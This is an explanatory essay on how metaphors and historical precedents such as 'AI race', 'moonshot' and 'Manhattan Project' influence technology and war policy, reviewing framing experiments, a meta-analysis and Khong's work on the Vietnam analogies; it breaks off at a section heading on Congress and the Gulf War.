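# How the race, moonshot and Manhattan Project metaphors have shaped technology policy

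## Metaphors, precedents and how to test their effect on a decision

Officials, executives and campaigners often describe a new technology in terms of something more familiar. Artificial intelligence (AI) becomes a race that a country must win, a cure for cancer becomes a moonshot, and clean energy needs a new Manhattan Project. These phrases appear in speeches, lobbyists' advertisements and the titles of national strategies. They may steer what governments do, and many writers assume that they do, but an official can also decide for other reasons (money, fear of a rival, pressure from industry) and choose the phrase afterwards because it sounds good. Telling these cases apart takes a little vocabulary and some tests that could show a phrase had no effect.

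### What "AI development is a race" implies

Lakoff and Johnson (2003) set out the standard account of metaphor in *Metaphors we live by*, first published in 1980. On their account, people who use a metaphor understand one kind of thing in terms of another. The thing under discussion is the target, and the more familiar thing is the source. In "AI development is a race", AI development is the target and a footrace is the source.

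Metaphors are politically useful because of their entailments, the conclusions they invite listeners to carry over from the source to the target. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, use the example "time is money". Money is a limited resource, so time becomes a limited resource too, and people talk of wasting, budgeting and investing it. Listeners who accept the comparison accept that conclusion without anyone arguing for it.

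A footrace has runners who all want to win, a ranking at every moment, a finish line and one winner. If AI development is a race, every country has a rank, the first to finish takes the prize, and anything that slows a country down, such as a safety rule, may make it lose. The metaphor highlights speed, rank and the single winner, but hides hazards that fall on everyone, because one runner's stumble does not injure the rest of the field. It also hides the option of stopping, because a runner who stops has lost. Lakoff and Johnson noticed something similar in the metaphor "argument is war", where people who are busy attacking and defending lose sight of the cooperative side of arguing. The European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) likewise criticizes the usual AI metaphors for stressing competition over cooperation.

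In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) check the race metaphor's implications against the facts. They argue that the space race had a finish line on the Moon, but AI has none. A leader in AI also does not reliably pull away, and its progress can help rivals catch up, which is unusual in a footrace. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek still released a similar model four months later, in part because o1 had shown that the approach worked.

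Arbel and Tokson allow for exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, and an AI system that could improve itself might in principle compound its advantage, though they doubt it would because hardware and electricity would limit it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing just as firmly but take that possibility much more seriously. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could arrive quickly and give one state a decisive advantage. Both sets of critics want governments to stop racing, but they disagree about whether the winner would gain a lasting advantage, and analysis of language can't settle that question because it is about technology.

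People also don't have to accept a metaphor's usual entailments. Real races have lanes, referees and drug tests, so a speaker could use the race metaphor to argue for rules. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn of "a race toward a brick wall", which uses the metaphor to argue against going faster.

### Metaphor, frame and precedent

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some causes, judgements and remedies over others. It need not contain a metaphor. For example, "regulation will cost American jobs" frames AI policy without comparing AI to anything. Researchers use the word in different ways, and *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) contrasts two of them. For the linguist Charles Fillmore, a frame was the background knowledge that a word calls up, as "buy" calls up "sell" and "cost". For the followers of Lakoff and Johnson, it is the mapping from a metaphor's source to its target.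 Stone warns that loose definitions lead people to credit frames with effects that the underlying theory does not predict, and that borrowed laboratory findings can then make such claims look better supported than they are.

Metaphors can frame a policy problem. The planning scholar Donald Schön argued in 1979 that the difficulty in social policy lies more in defining problems than in solving them, and that people often define them through metaphors. His classic example is housing. If a slum is described as a "blight" or a disease, medical remedies such as surgery follow, as UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* retells it. If the same kind of housing is described as a natural community under threat, it calls for protection, according to a summary by the publisher John Benjamins. The example establishes only that the words and the remedies fit together, because a planner who already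 wanted to clear the site would also have had reason to call it blighted.

A precedent is a past case that people use to reason about a present one. Technology policy has two favourites.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. Its name came from an Army engineering office in Manhattan and became famous after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. People have since used the name for almost any programme that commits scientists and public money to one urgent technical goal.

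NASA, the American space agency, landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969 through its Apollo programme, eight years after President John F. Kennedy set the goal. "Moonshot", which once meant a launch towards the Moon, came to mean any large, costly effort towards one dramatic goal. People also came to use the landing as a stock argument that a country that can put a man on the Moon can surely achieve some other goal.

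The same words can work as a metaphor or as a precedent. A call for "a Manhattan Project for batteries" is a metaphor if it means "spend a lot, soon", and an appeal to precedent if it means a single agency, a secret site and a deadline. Historians can check whether the original project had those features and whether they helped. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review of the metaphors in AI policy, uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably because people seem to process the two in similar ways. The distinction between metaphor and precedent is still useful for tracing influence, because a copied structure leaves evidence in budgets and organisation charts that a figure of speech does not.

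### When "race" is a statement of fact

"Moonshot" is plainly a metaphor when the subject is cancer. "Race" is harder to classify because rivals sometimes do compete to be first, so calling something a race can be a metaphor, an accurate description or a false one. The claim that rivals are in an arms race, building up weapons in response to each other, can be checked against evidence. So can a gap claim, the claim that a rival is ahead by a stated amount. The best-known example is the "missile gap" that American politicians believed in at the end of the 1950s.

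*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives wartime nuclear weapons as its main example of a genuine race and notes that no part of American car policy is based on "winning the car race" against China. Whether AI is a race is disputed. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, wrote in 2025 that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thinks the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction, that almost all of its promoters are in the West, and that the actual race is mainly among American companies.

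*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, examines whether states are behaving as they would in a real race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match the most competent people at most mental tasks.) In mid-2025 governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and anyone could download many of the best models. A state in a real race would be unlikely to allow any of this. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is not yet subject to the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

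This is decent evidence, though there is less of it than the number of papers suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's two co-authors, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. The evidence is also limited to public behaviour. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public".

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) describes a case in which rivals really are going as fast as they can, but going fast is not clearly good for them. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, compares them to champions playing fierce chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. A simple true-or-false verdict on the claim "they are racing" would miss this case, because the claim would be true of the rivals' behaviour but false of their interests.

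The answer can also change over time. Arbel and Tokson argue that race language may help create the race it describes. One country invests because it believes it is in a race, the other sees a threat and responds, and the response looks like proof of a race. Rendall and colleagues have the same worry about China.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race, which include pressure to cut corners on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the narrative had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

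A false belief in a race and real competition can each weaken precautions without the other. A government that wrongly believes it is in a race may drop its safety rules, while companies that never mention a race may still skip tests because a competitor is about to release a product. Better information would help the government but not the companies. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) treats the difference as unimportant, since a race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". That is reasonable if the only question is whether precautions suffer. But the difference matters for judging whether the language did the damage, because in a real race the rival's behaviour may explain both the language and the decision.

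### Four roles in a decision

A metaphor helps cause a decision if people would have decided differently without it or with another metaphor. It can do so early, by determining what officials think the problem is, or late, by changing the outcome of a vote. The Institute for Law & AI lists five points where metaphors can have influence: invention, research on a technology's effects, the regulatory agenda, the policy debate, and the work of legislatures and courts. Some of these influences are easy to overlook. For example, a government's definition of "AI" affects which measures it uses to judge which country is ahead.

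By contrast, people who use a past programme as an organisational model copy its structure, such as its agency, budget, secrecy or deadline. They may have decided to act before anyone mentioned Apollo, in which case the precedent shapes how they act.

A metaphor serves as justification after the fact when a decision rests on other grounds and the metaphor supplies the public reason. Arbel and Tokson call the race "a convenient alibi" for labs that give safety a low priority, and Ó hÉigeartaigh points out that many promoters of race language gain from it through investment and permissive rules. This gain does not prove bad faith, and Rendall and colleagues accept that some of these people probably believe what they say. A metaphor used as justification can also be a partial cause of the decision. If a bill could not have passed without a respectable reason, the metaphor that supplied the reason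 helped to pass it, even if it changed nobody's view of the merits.

The remaining uses are ornamental, meaning that removing the phrase would make the speech duller but leave the policy unchanged. An ornamental phrase may come to affect policy later. Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, grants that "race" may be an acceptable turn of phrase in a strategy, but expects problems when governments turn to the measures AI ethics requires, because a state that badly wants an advantage may sidestep them.

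### Four tests

A metaphor can only have influenced a decision if the decision-makers took it up beforehand, which may have been long before it appeared in a document's title. The White House revoked safety reporting rules for AI companies in January 2025 and published a plan called "Winning the Race" six months later. But President Biden's advisers had already been telling reporters in private about the need to beat China, so the plan's date doesn't show that the race language was a justification after the fact. Even when the language did come first, that is weak evidence of influence, because a phrase that has circulated for decades will precede any recent decision, whether or not it affected it.

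To test whether a metaphor influenced a decision, look for features that the metaphor would explain and rival explanations would not. Lighter regulation is weak evidence that race language had an effect, because ordinary lobbying could also produce it. Tight limits on sales to the rival would be better evidence, since companies seldom lobby to lose customers. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which would be surprising if the race metaphor were driving policy. However, a sincere fear of China would also lead to tight limits, so such limits can't show whether the metaphor or fear was responsible. Distinguishing those two requires features that only the metaphor would explain, such as a fixed deadline or a single showpiece goal where the technical problem calls for neither.

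The Institute for Law & AI says a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable, but a factual claim inside it can be false, such as the claim that a rival is ahead. One test is therefore whether a decision survives the discovery that such a claim was false. If officials learn that the rival is behind or not competing and continue anyway, the claim was not what kept the policy going. It may still have started the policy, because by then the programme has staff, contractors and new purposes that can sustain it.

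One way to test a metaphor's effect is to check whether people who used it chose opposite policies. Rendall and colleagues cite two proposals for a Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and a year earlier the policy writer Samuel Hammond had called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project for AI safety. The metaphor clearly did not determine the goal, but it may have influenced the form, since anyone who asks for a Manhattan Project is presumably asking for something large, urgent and public.

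The roles should leave different traces:

| Role | Language came first? | Distinctive features? | Survives disproof? | Opposite policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Yes | Yes | Less likely, unless the policy has gained other supports | Rare |
| Organisational model | Before the design, perhaps after the choice to act | Yes, in the structure | Often | Possible, with similar structures |
| Justification after the fact | Usually not | No | Yes, with a new reason | Common |
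| Ornament | Either | No | Yes | Common |

A Soviet episode in the Institute for Law & AI's review suggests how the answers combine. In the early 1950s, anti-American campaigns attacked cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a "bourgeois pseudoscience". Marxist-Leninist philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet science came to treat computers only as aids to human thinking. Research shifted towards managing large, complex systems, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

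The language came before the shift in research. The state also went on building computers, which it prized, and turned away only from the human-like kind, a pattern that general hostility to American science does not predict. But the same campaigns hit genetics and linguistics, where the dispute about thinking machines was hardly the issue, so politics could account for much of the damage without the metaphor. The quarrel over the comparison probably influenced which part of computing suffered, but it is much less clear that the field would have escaped without that quarrel.

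## Experiments on metaphors and public opinion

Experimenters can test a metaphor's effect on a small scale by writing two versions of a text that differ only in the metaphor and handing them out at random. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the metaphor is the likely reason. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, since nobody can rerun Soviet history without the campaign against cybernetics. Such experiments are the cleanest test of one way a metaphor could affect a decision, by changing what the public wants. They cover only the first step, the change in opinion, because the participants are students and paid volunteers who don't make policy.

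### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Thibodeau and Boroditsky wrote a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The report described crime to half of the readers as a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and to the other half as a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same statistics, including a rise from 330 murders a year to more than 500. Readers then wrote down what Addison should do.

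The researchers had first asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a literal beast or virus. People wanted to capture the beast and kill or cage it. They wanted to trace the virus to its source and stop it spreading. If readers think about crime in the same way, those who read "beast" should ask for police and prisons, and those who read "virus" should ask for action on causes such as poverty and bad schools. Two coders therefore sorted the answers into enforcement and reform, without knowing which version each person had read.

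In the first experiment, with students at two Californian universities, 74% of the answers from those who read the "beast" version of the report favoured enforcement, against 56% from those who read the "virus" version. Only 3% of the students said the metaphor had influenced them most. Most pointed to the statistics, which were the same in both versions.

Four online experiments followed, each with a change to the design:

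| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | What people did | People recruited | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several phrases | Proposed a remedy | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | One word, in the first sentence | Proposed a remedy | 347 | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Only in a word exercise before the report | Proposed a remedy | 312 | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | One word, in the first sentence | Chose an issue to investigate | 185 | 40% | 22% |
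| 5 | One word, in the last sentence | Chose an issue to investigate | 190 | 31% | 36% |

Two of the experiments found no effect. In the third, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that contained neither word, so thinking of the word is not enough, and it has to describe crime. In the fifth, the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor works by influencing how people interpret what they read next. For example, their report said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could suggest either an attack or an infection.

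If they are right, a metaphor in a strategy's title matters more than one in the last line of a speech. But the fourth and fifth experiments had fewer than 200 people each, and with samples of that size an unreliable effect would also appear in some experiments and not in others.

The paper became famous for comparing the metaphor's effect with that of party politics. The researchers reported that changing one word shifted answers by 18 to 22 points, while Republicans differed from everybody else by only 8. But the metaphor might only have affected which remedy came to mind first. To test this, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, gave people a list of remedies to choose from, and the metaphor still affected their choices.

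### The follow-up with plain language

All of these experiments compared one metaphor with another, so they couldn't show whether either one changed what people would otherwise have thought. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) added a version that began "Crime is a problem". It also tested versions without the supporting phrases about weakened defences, and two of its four experiments asked for people's preferences both before and after they read the text.

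Participants ranked five remedies: street patrols, longer prison sentences, neighbourhood watch programmes, better schooling, and jobs and welfare. Following the earlier work, Steen and colleagues counted the first three as enforcement. Each person's score was the number of enforcement measures among their top two choices.

The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The first had 253 participants in the Netherlands, and the others had 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States. In the largest, the average score was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem". Reading about crime did change the scores. In the second experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the text to 1.15 after it, whichever version people read.

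The first three experiments were too small to be conclusive, since each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people to have a good chance of detecting one, and they recruited for the fourth experiment accordingly.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the null result came from one ambiguous remedy, neighbourhood watch. In 2011 people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), but by 2014 a new group rated it 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky recoded it as reform and reanalysed the people in the fourth Dutch experiment who had read the original "beast" and "virus" texts. With this coding, "beast" readers chose enforcement 4.9 percentage points more often than "virus" readers. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran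 a new experiment with 526 people, in which the gap was 5.1 points.

The recoding is only partly convincing. Under the old coding, "virus" readers in the combined data favoured enforcement more, the opposite of the predicted effect. Because moving one answer to another category reverses the result, the finding is not robust, even if the researchers used a separate rating study to justify the move.

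Their other new experiment is better evidence because it left out neighbourhood watch. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and school reform, and 61.0% chose patrols after "beast", compared with 53.4% after "virus". If the metaphor had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Party mattered far more than the metaphor in this experiment. Patrols were the choice of 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats.

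Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to the comparison with "problem". In their ratings, "Crime is a problem ravaging the city" made crime sound much less severe (58 out of 100) than "beast" (80) or "virus" (78), so "problem" differs from the metaphors in severity as well as in being literal. "Horrific problem" matched the metaphors on severity but sounded more conventional. The objection is fair for research on how metaphor works in the mind. It matters less for policy, because an official who drops the word "race" will replace it with ordinary words that are also duller, and the relevant effect is that of both changes together.

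### How large is the average effect?

A meta-analysis combined the results of 91 experiments from 2000 to 2017, with 34,783 participants in total, and gave more weight to the more precise experiments. To be included, an experiment had to compare presenting a political issue with a metaphor and without one. The four Dutch experiments met this requirement, but the 2011 crime study did not because it had no version without a metaphor.

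Across all 91 experiments, the effect size d was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.14. d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the answers. By convention, a d of about 0.2 or less is small.

Suppose attitudes to a policy follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and everyone above a fixed point supports the policy. If half of people start above that point and the metaphor moves the average by d standard deviations without changing the spread, the new share of supporters is Φ(d), the proportion of a normal distribution below the point d standard deviations above its average.

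| Experiments | Number | d | Support rises from 50% to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 | 0.11 | 54% |
| Metaphorical words | 55 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Metaphorical concepts | 36 | 0.22 | 59% |

The gain shrinks when opinion is lopsided. If only 20% support the policy at first, an effect of 0.11 raises support to about 23%. These figures are rough, because real attitudes may not follow a bell curve and a metaphor may move some people a lot and others not at all. On these figures, the average effect could decide a close referendum but would not be noticeable in most other votes.

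Reversing the same calculation puts the crime experiments on this scale. The original result, 74% against 56%, corresponds to a d of about 0.5. The choice between patrols and schools gives about 0.2, and the recoded data give about 0.1. These figures somewhat overstate the metaphors' effect, because two metaphors that push opinion in opposite directions should differ more from each other than either does from plain language.

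Experiments can test metaphorical words or metaphorical concepts, and the difference matters for race language. In an experiment on words, politicians might "battle" and "attack" each other in one version and disagree in the other. An experiment on concepts presents the whole subject in terms of something else, with or without figurative words. For example, news reports that focus on who is ahead in the polls present an election as a race, even if no candidate "runs" or is "neck and neck". Claims about which country leads in AI, and by how many months, do much the same. If metaphorical concepts have the larger effect, counting how often officials say "race" would miss most of that effect.

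There are reasons to distrust the 0.22, though. Readers who learn who is ahead in the polls get different facts from readers who learn what the candidates propose, so some of the effect may come from the information. The researchers also decided which frames were metaphorical partly from their names, counting a "view frame", for instance, because a view is literally something like a landscape. On science and education, the category closest to technology policy, the effect of concepts was only 0.11.

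Metaphors changed people's beliefs, such as who is to blame or how serious a threat is, more than their attitudes, such as which policy they prefer. The effect sizes were 0.29 for beliefs and 0.10 for attitudes. For metaphorical words alone, the gap was wider, at 0.27 and 0.03, although only 16 experiments measured beliefs and the true effect on beliefs could be as low as 0.06. This suggests that race language may persuade people that a rival is dangerous without making them want any particular policy.

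The ten experiments that measured intentions, such as whether people planned to vote, found no significant effect. None of the 91 experiments measured actual political behaviour.

The average may also be a little too high. Small experiments tended to report larger effects, which happens when small experiments that find nothing stay unpublished. Effects averaged 0.13 in journal articles and 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter, though that difference could be chance. However, a standard method for estimating missing studies found only one, which left the average at 0.11. The pattern of p-values also showed no sign that researchers had kept trying new analyses until one gave a significant result.

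### Why results vary so much

Individual results vary widely around the average of 0.11, as is common in research on framing. *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of experiments on issues such as pensions and welfare, reports clear effects in about 30% of studies, none in 9% and mixed results in most of the others. Even the clear effects can be modest. In one case, a message about the need for pension reform cut opposition to a higher retirement age from 38.3% to 33.4%.

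The familiarity of a metaphor may explain some of the variation. For *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (2022), Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong wrote an opinion article that called for the United Nations to intervene between two invented countries. The region risked being "trapped" in war in the version with conventional metaphors, "entangled" in the version with novel ones and "involved" in the literal version.

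In three experiments with 1,240 people, the novel metaphors worked mainly indirectly. They led readers to think better of the writing, and readers who did so were also more supportive of the policy. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect, since people who already like a policy may judge an article arguing for it more favorably. If novelty does help, "race" and "moonshot" are at a disadvantage because officials have used them for decades.

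These numbers are modest given the reputation of political metaphors for persuading people. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a review of 109 studies, offers part of an explanation. Scholars who analyse speeches and articles typically report stronger effects in line with the metaphor than researchers who measure how people respond. The text analysts also choose more negative and extreme metaphors, so some of the gap may be real. But a persuasive reading of a speech is not evidence that the speech persuaded anyone, and much of the criticism of race language in AI policy relies on such readings.

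### War and race language on climate change

The closest direct test of the word "race" comes from climate policy. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave people a short invented article on American efforts to cut carbon emissions. It described a war against climate change, a race against it or simply the "issue" of climate change. The war version said the whole country should join a "deadly battle". The researchers also varied the time available, from about ten years to a hundred. About 3,000 Americans took part online, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*.

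People who read about climate change as a war saw more urgency and risk than people who read about it as a race, and were more willing to save energy and change other habits. These differences held regardless of the time available. Readers of a version with neither metaphor tended to fall in between, so the race metaphor seems, if anything, to have made climate change feel less urgent than plain language did.

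One possible reason is that races are usually sporting events, while war involves death and enemies. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) note in *The Psychology of Framing* that the language of competition also fits a basketball game or a spelling bee.

The result is weak evidence about the metaphor of a race between countries, however. In the climate article, everyone races against the same problem, and nobody loses if it is solved. The AI race metaphor adds a rival, such as China or another company, who wins if the runner slows down. Flusberg and colleagues also asked only about urgency and conservation. An experiment would need to ask about safety rules or treaties to show whether race language weakens support for them.

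Later work on the war metaphor has given weaker results. In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) tested revised versions of the war and plain articles on 126 Americans, half of them liberal Democrats and half conservative Republicans. After reading the war article, people reported more fear than before, especially the Republicans. Support for climate action rose among the Democrats but did not rise significantly among the Republicans.

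Those comparisons are between people's answers before and after reading. The two randomly assigned groups differed little from each other. On a scale from 7 to 42, support after reading averaged 29.6 for the war article and 29.2 for the plain one, a d of about 0.04. Final levels of fear did not differ significantly either. Gaele and colleagues had also added exclamation marks and an "enemy" to the war article and removed exclamation marks from the plain one, so the metaphor was not the only difference. A Croatian experiment with 310 people likewise found no significant difference between the war metaphor and the word "problem".

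Metaphors of danger need not make people give up. In another climate experiment, 1,542 speakers of American English read about a "cliff edge" or a "minefield". Both metaphors made people think that success was more feasible, although the researchers had suspected that such language might encourage fatalism.

### When people hear opposing frames

Nearly all of these experiments showed each person a single metaphor, but in politics people usually hear several, often from speakers who disagree. For example, someone who hears that America must win the AI race may also hear Arbel and Tokson's reply that it is running towards a brick wall.

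Researchers know much less about how people respond to competing frames. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage*, a review of how people respond to descriptions of inequality, notes that few studies have tested competing frames, although journalism and politics often expose people to both. The meta-analysis of 91 experiments doesn't fill this gap because it used only the response to the first frame each person saw.

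The simplest expectation is that metaphors with equal and opposite effects cancel out. If one metaphor would raise support for a policy from 50% to 54% and its rival would lower it by the same amount, people who hear both should end up near 50%. A pollster would see no change and might conclude that the metaphors had no effect. But if one side dropped its metaphor, support would move by four points, so each side has a reason to keep using its own even when neither appears to be gaining. If one metaphor is stronger, some of its effect should remain.

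This arithmetic assumes that people respond to two metaphors as they do to one, and they may not. In the rating study behind their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky told 242 people that one official in Addison called crime a virus and another called it a beast, then asked which remedy each official supported. People tended to match patrols and prison sentences with the official who said "beast", and jobs, schools and neighbourhood watch with the one who said "virus".

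When the two metaphors appear side by side, people can infer from them what each speaker wants. Similarly, a voter who hears "race with China" may learn more about the speaker than about AI. Flusberg and colleagues take a related view of framing in general. They argue that it is reasonable for people to respond differently to different wordings, because the wordings convey different information.

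Steen and colleagues asked people for their preferences before they read the text in two experiments. In both, those preferences strongly predicted what people chose after reading, and the metaphor did not.

Some debates resemble the single-metaphor experiments more than an even contest between metaphors. Officials under both Biden and Trump have talked of beating China in AI, so many Americans may hear the race metaphor often and its rivals seldom. An experiment could then miss the metaphor's effect, because even the people who read the version without it have already heard it for years. One more mention may add nothing, even if the years of repetition changed their minds.

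## How officials use metaphors and historical precedents

Small groups of officials and legislators, rather than voters, usually decide whether to fund a weapon or regulate a technology. They know more about the subject than the people in survey experiments, argue about it for weeks and often have a career or a budget at stake. The small average effect of metaphors on public opinion (a d of 0.11) may therefore not apply to them. Their knowledge and settled views could make them harder to sway. But they also face unfamiliar problems under pressure, when people tend to reason from past cases, according to Houghton (2009), in *Political Psychology*. Most of the research on officials is about decisions on war and covers precedents more than metaphors.

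### What officials use a precedent for

On 21 July 1965, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers discussed whether to send 100,000 troops to South Vietnam. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador there, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" He meant the 1938 agreement that let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, a year before the Second World War began.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, uses Lodge's remark to show the logical form of a historical analogy:

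AX : BX :: AY : BY

Western inaction at Munich was followed by a world war, so Lodge inferred that inaction in Vietnam would lead to one too. His inference depends on the assumptions that inaction caused the Second World War and that it would have the same effect in Vietnam.

Khong argues that officials use such analogies for six tasks. With the Korean War as the precedent for Vietnam, the answers are roughly these:

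1. **Define the situation.** North Vietnam is invading its neighbour, as North Korea did in 1950.
2. **Assess the stakes.** If the invasion succeeds, the United States will face a bigger war later.
3. **Find a remedy.** Send American forces.
4. **Predict success.** The chances are good, because American forces saved South Korea.
5. **Judge morality.** Defending a country under attack is right.
6. **Identify risks.** China may enter the war, as it did when American troops advanced through North Korea.

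How officials describe a situation largely determines what they do about it, since the obvious response to an invasion is to repel it. Schön called this "generative metaphor". In his housing example, calling a slum a blight or a natural community largely determined whether the planner would clear it or protect it.

The last three tasks are easier with a precedent than with a metaphor such as blight. Korea had a known outcome, so officials could use it to make forecasts.

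### Why Johnson escalated gradually

Officials often mention the past, but they might have made the same decisions anyway. According to Brookings (2016), an American think tank, policymakers use history to justify policies they have already chosen about as often as they seem to want to learn from it.

Khong's evidence against the second reading starts with the options that Johnson rejected. Johnson made two main decisions in 1965, to bomb North Vietnam in February and to send ground troops in July. *Analogies at War* compares what he chose with the alternatives:

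| Decision | Milder options | Chosen | Harsher options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air war | Occasional retaliation | Gradually increasing attacks | Massive, continuous bombing |
| Ground war | Withdraw, or continue as before | Send 100,000 troops | Heavy attacks by strategic bombers, or call up the reserves and declare an emergency |

Khong thinks the lessons officials drew from the Korean War explain why Johnson escalated gradually in Vietnam instead of withdrawing or choosing a harsher option. Officials had concluded from Korea that the United States should intervene but avoid provoking China, and gradual escalation fit both lessons. The usual explanation for the war is containment, the American policy of stopping the spread of communism. Containment explains why Johnson didn't withdraw, but not why he rejected the harsher options, which would have served the same purpose and had the support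 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces.

Khong interviewed senior officials, read newly declassified documents and counted the analogies they used in public and in private. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea and Munich even in secret meetings, where they had no public to win over. This is good evidence that the analogies weren't only for speeches, but it doesn't prove that they changed anyone's mind, because officials also need to persuade each other. For example, three of Lodge's colleagues had already attacked the case against sending troops before he mentioned Munich.

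The gradual approach has other explanations. In *LBJ's Flawed Plan*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro agrees that Korea was foremost in Johnson's mind, but adds that Johnson had expensive domestic programmes to protect and wanted a short, cheap war. That would be a reason to avoid calling up the reserves even without the memory of Korea. Johnson and his aides were also pessimistic about their prospects in 1965, which is surprising if Korea had led them to expect success.

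Fear of China is an awkward case for Khong's argument too. China had fought American troops only fifteen years earlier, and its behaviour then was direct evidence of what it might do next. An official could learn from that behaviour without believing Vietnam was like Korea in any other way.

Khong's argument is therefore more convincing about how the United States fought than about why it fought. Similarly, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy wanted the Soviet missiles removed regardless of precedent. But he chose a naval blockade over an air strike partly because he feared repeating the mistakes of 1914, and partly because a surprise attack would look like "Pearl Harbor in reverse".

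### Why one precedent comes to mind and not another

The Korean analogy probably appealed to Johnson partly because Korea and Vietnam are both in Asia, as Houghton notes. That resemblance is little help in predicting how a war will go. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that the two wars had different causes, since the major communist powers directed the Korean War while the conflict in Vietnam had local roots. Military options that had seemed to work in Korea failed in Vietnam.

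Personal experience also influences which precedents officials use. George Ball, who argued against sending American troops to Vietnam, warned of "another Dien Bien Phu", the 1954 battle that ended French rule there. He had worked as a lawyer for the French in the last years of that rule.

President Carter's advisers divided similarly after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, recommended patience because negotiation had freed the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Vance had been a presidential envoy to South Korea during that crisis. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, preferred the example of Entebbe, where Israeli commandos rescued hostages in 1976. He had been in Israel while officials there were planning the raid. Carter tried negotiation first and then a rescue, which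 failed badly. Both advisers served the same president, so their disagreement wasn't partisan. It may have reflected temperament, if a cautious adviser prefers both negotiation and the precedent that supports it.

*If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (Spellman and Holyoak, 1992) summarises psychological research showing that people recall a past case mainly because of obvious surface similarities, but pay more attention to causes once they start comparing it with the present. Officials could therefore reason carefully about a precedent that came to mind mainly because it looked similar.

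The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested the influence of such accidents in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). In two studies, 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. In a third study, 42 political science undergraduates recommended a response to an invented international crisis. Details that recalled past conflicts, such as Munich or Vietnam, influenced their recommendations despite having no bearing on what to do.

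The crisis study shows that irrelevant cues can matter, but with only 42 students it gives a poor idea of how much. The results for coaches and sportswriters are more relevant to officials, because the cues influenced them even though they were judging something they knew well. But they had little reason to be careful, because the players were fictional.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are so famous that they would come to mind for almost any large technical project, whether or not it resembled them. This is a reason to be suspicious when officials compare a new project to either one.

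### Congress and the Gulf War

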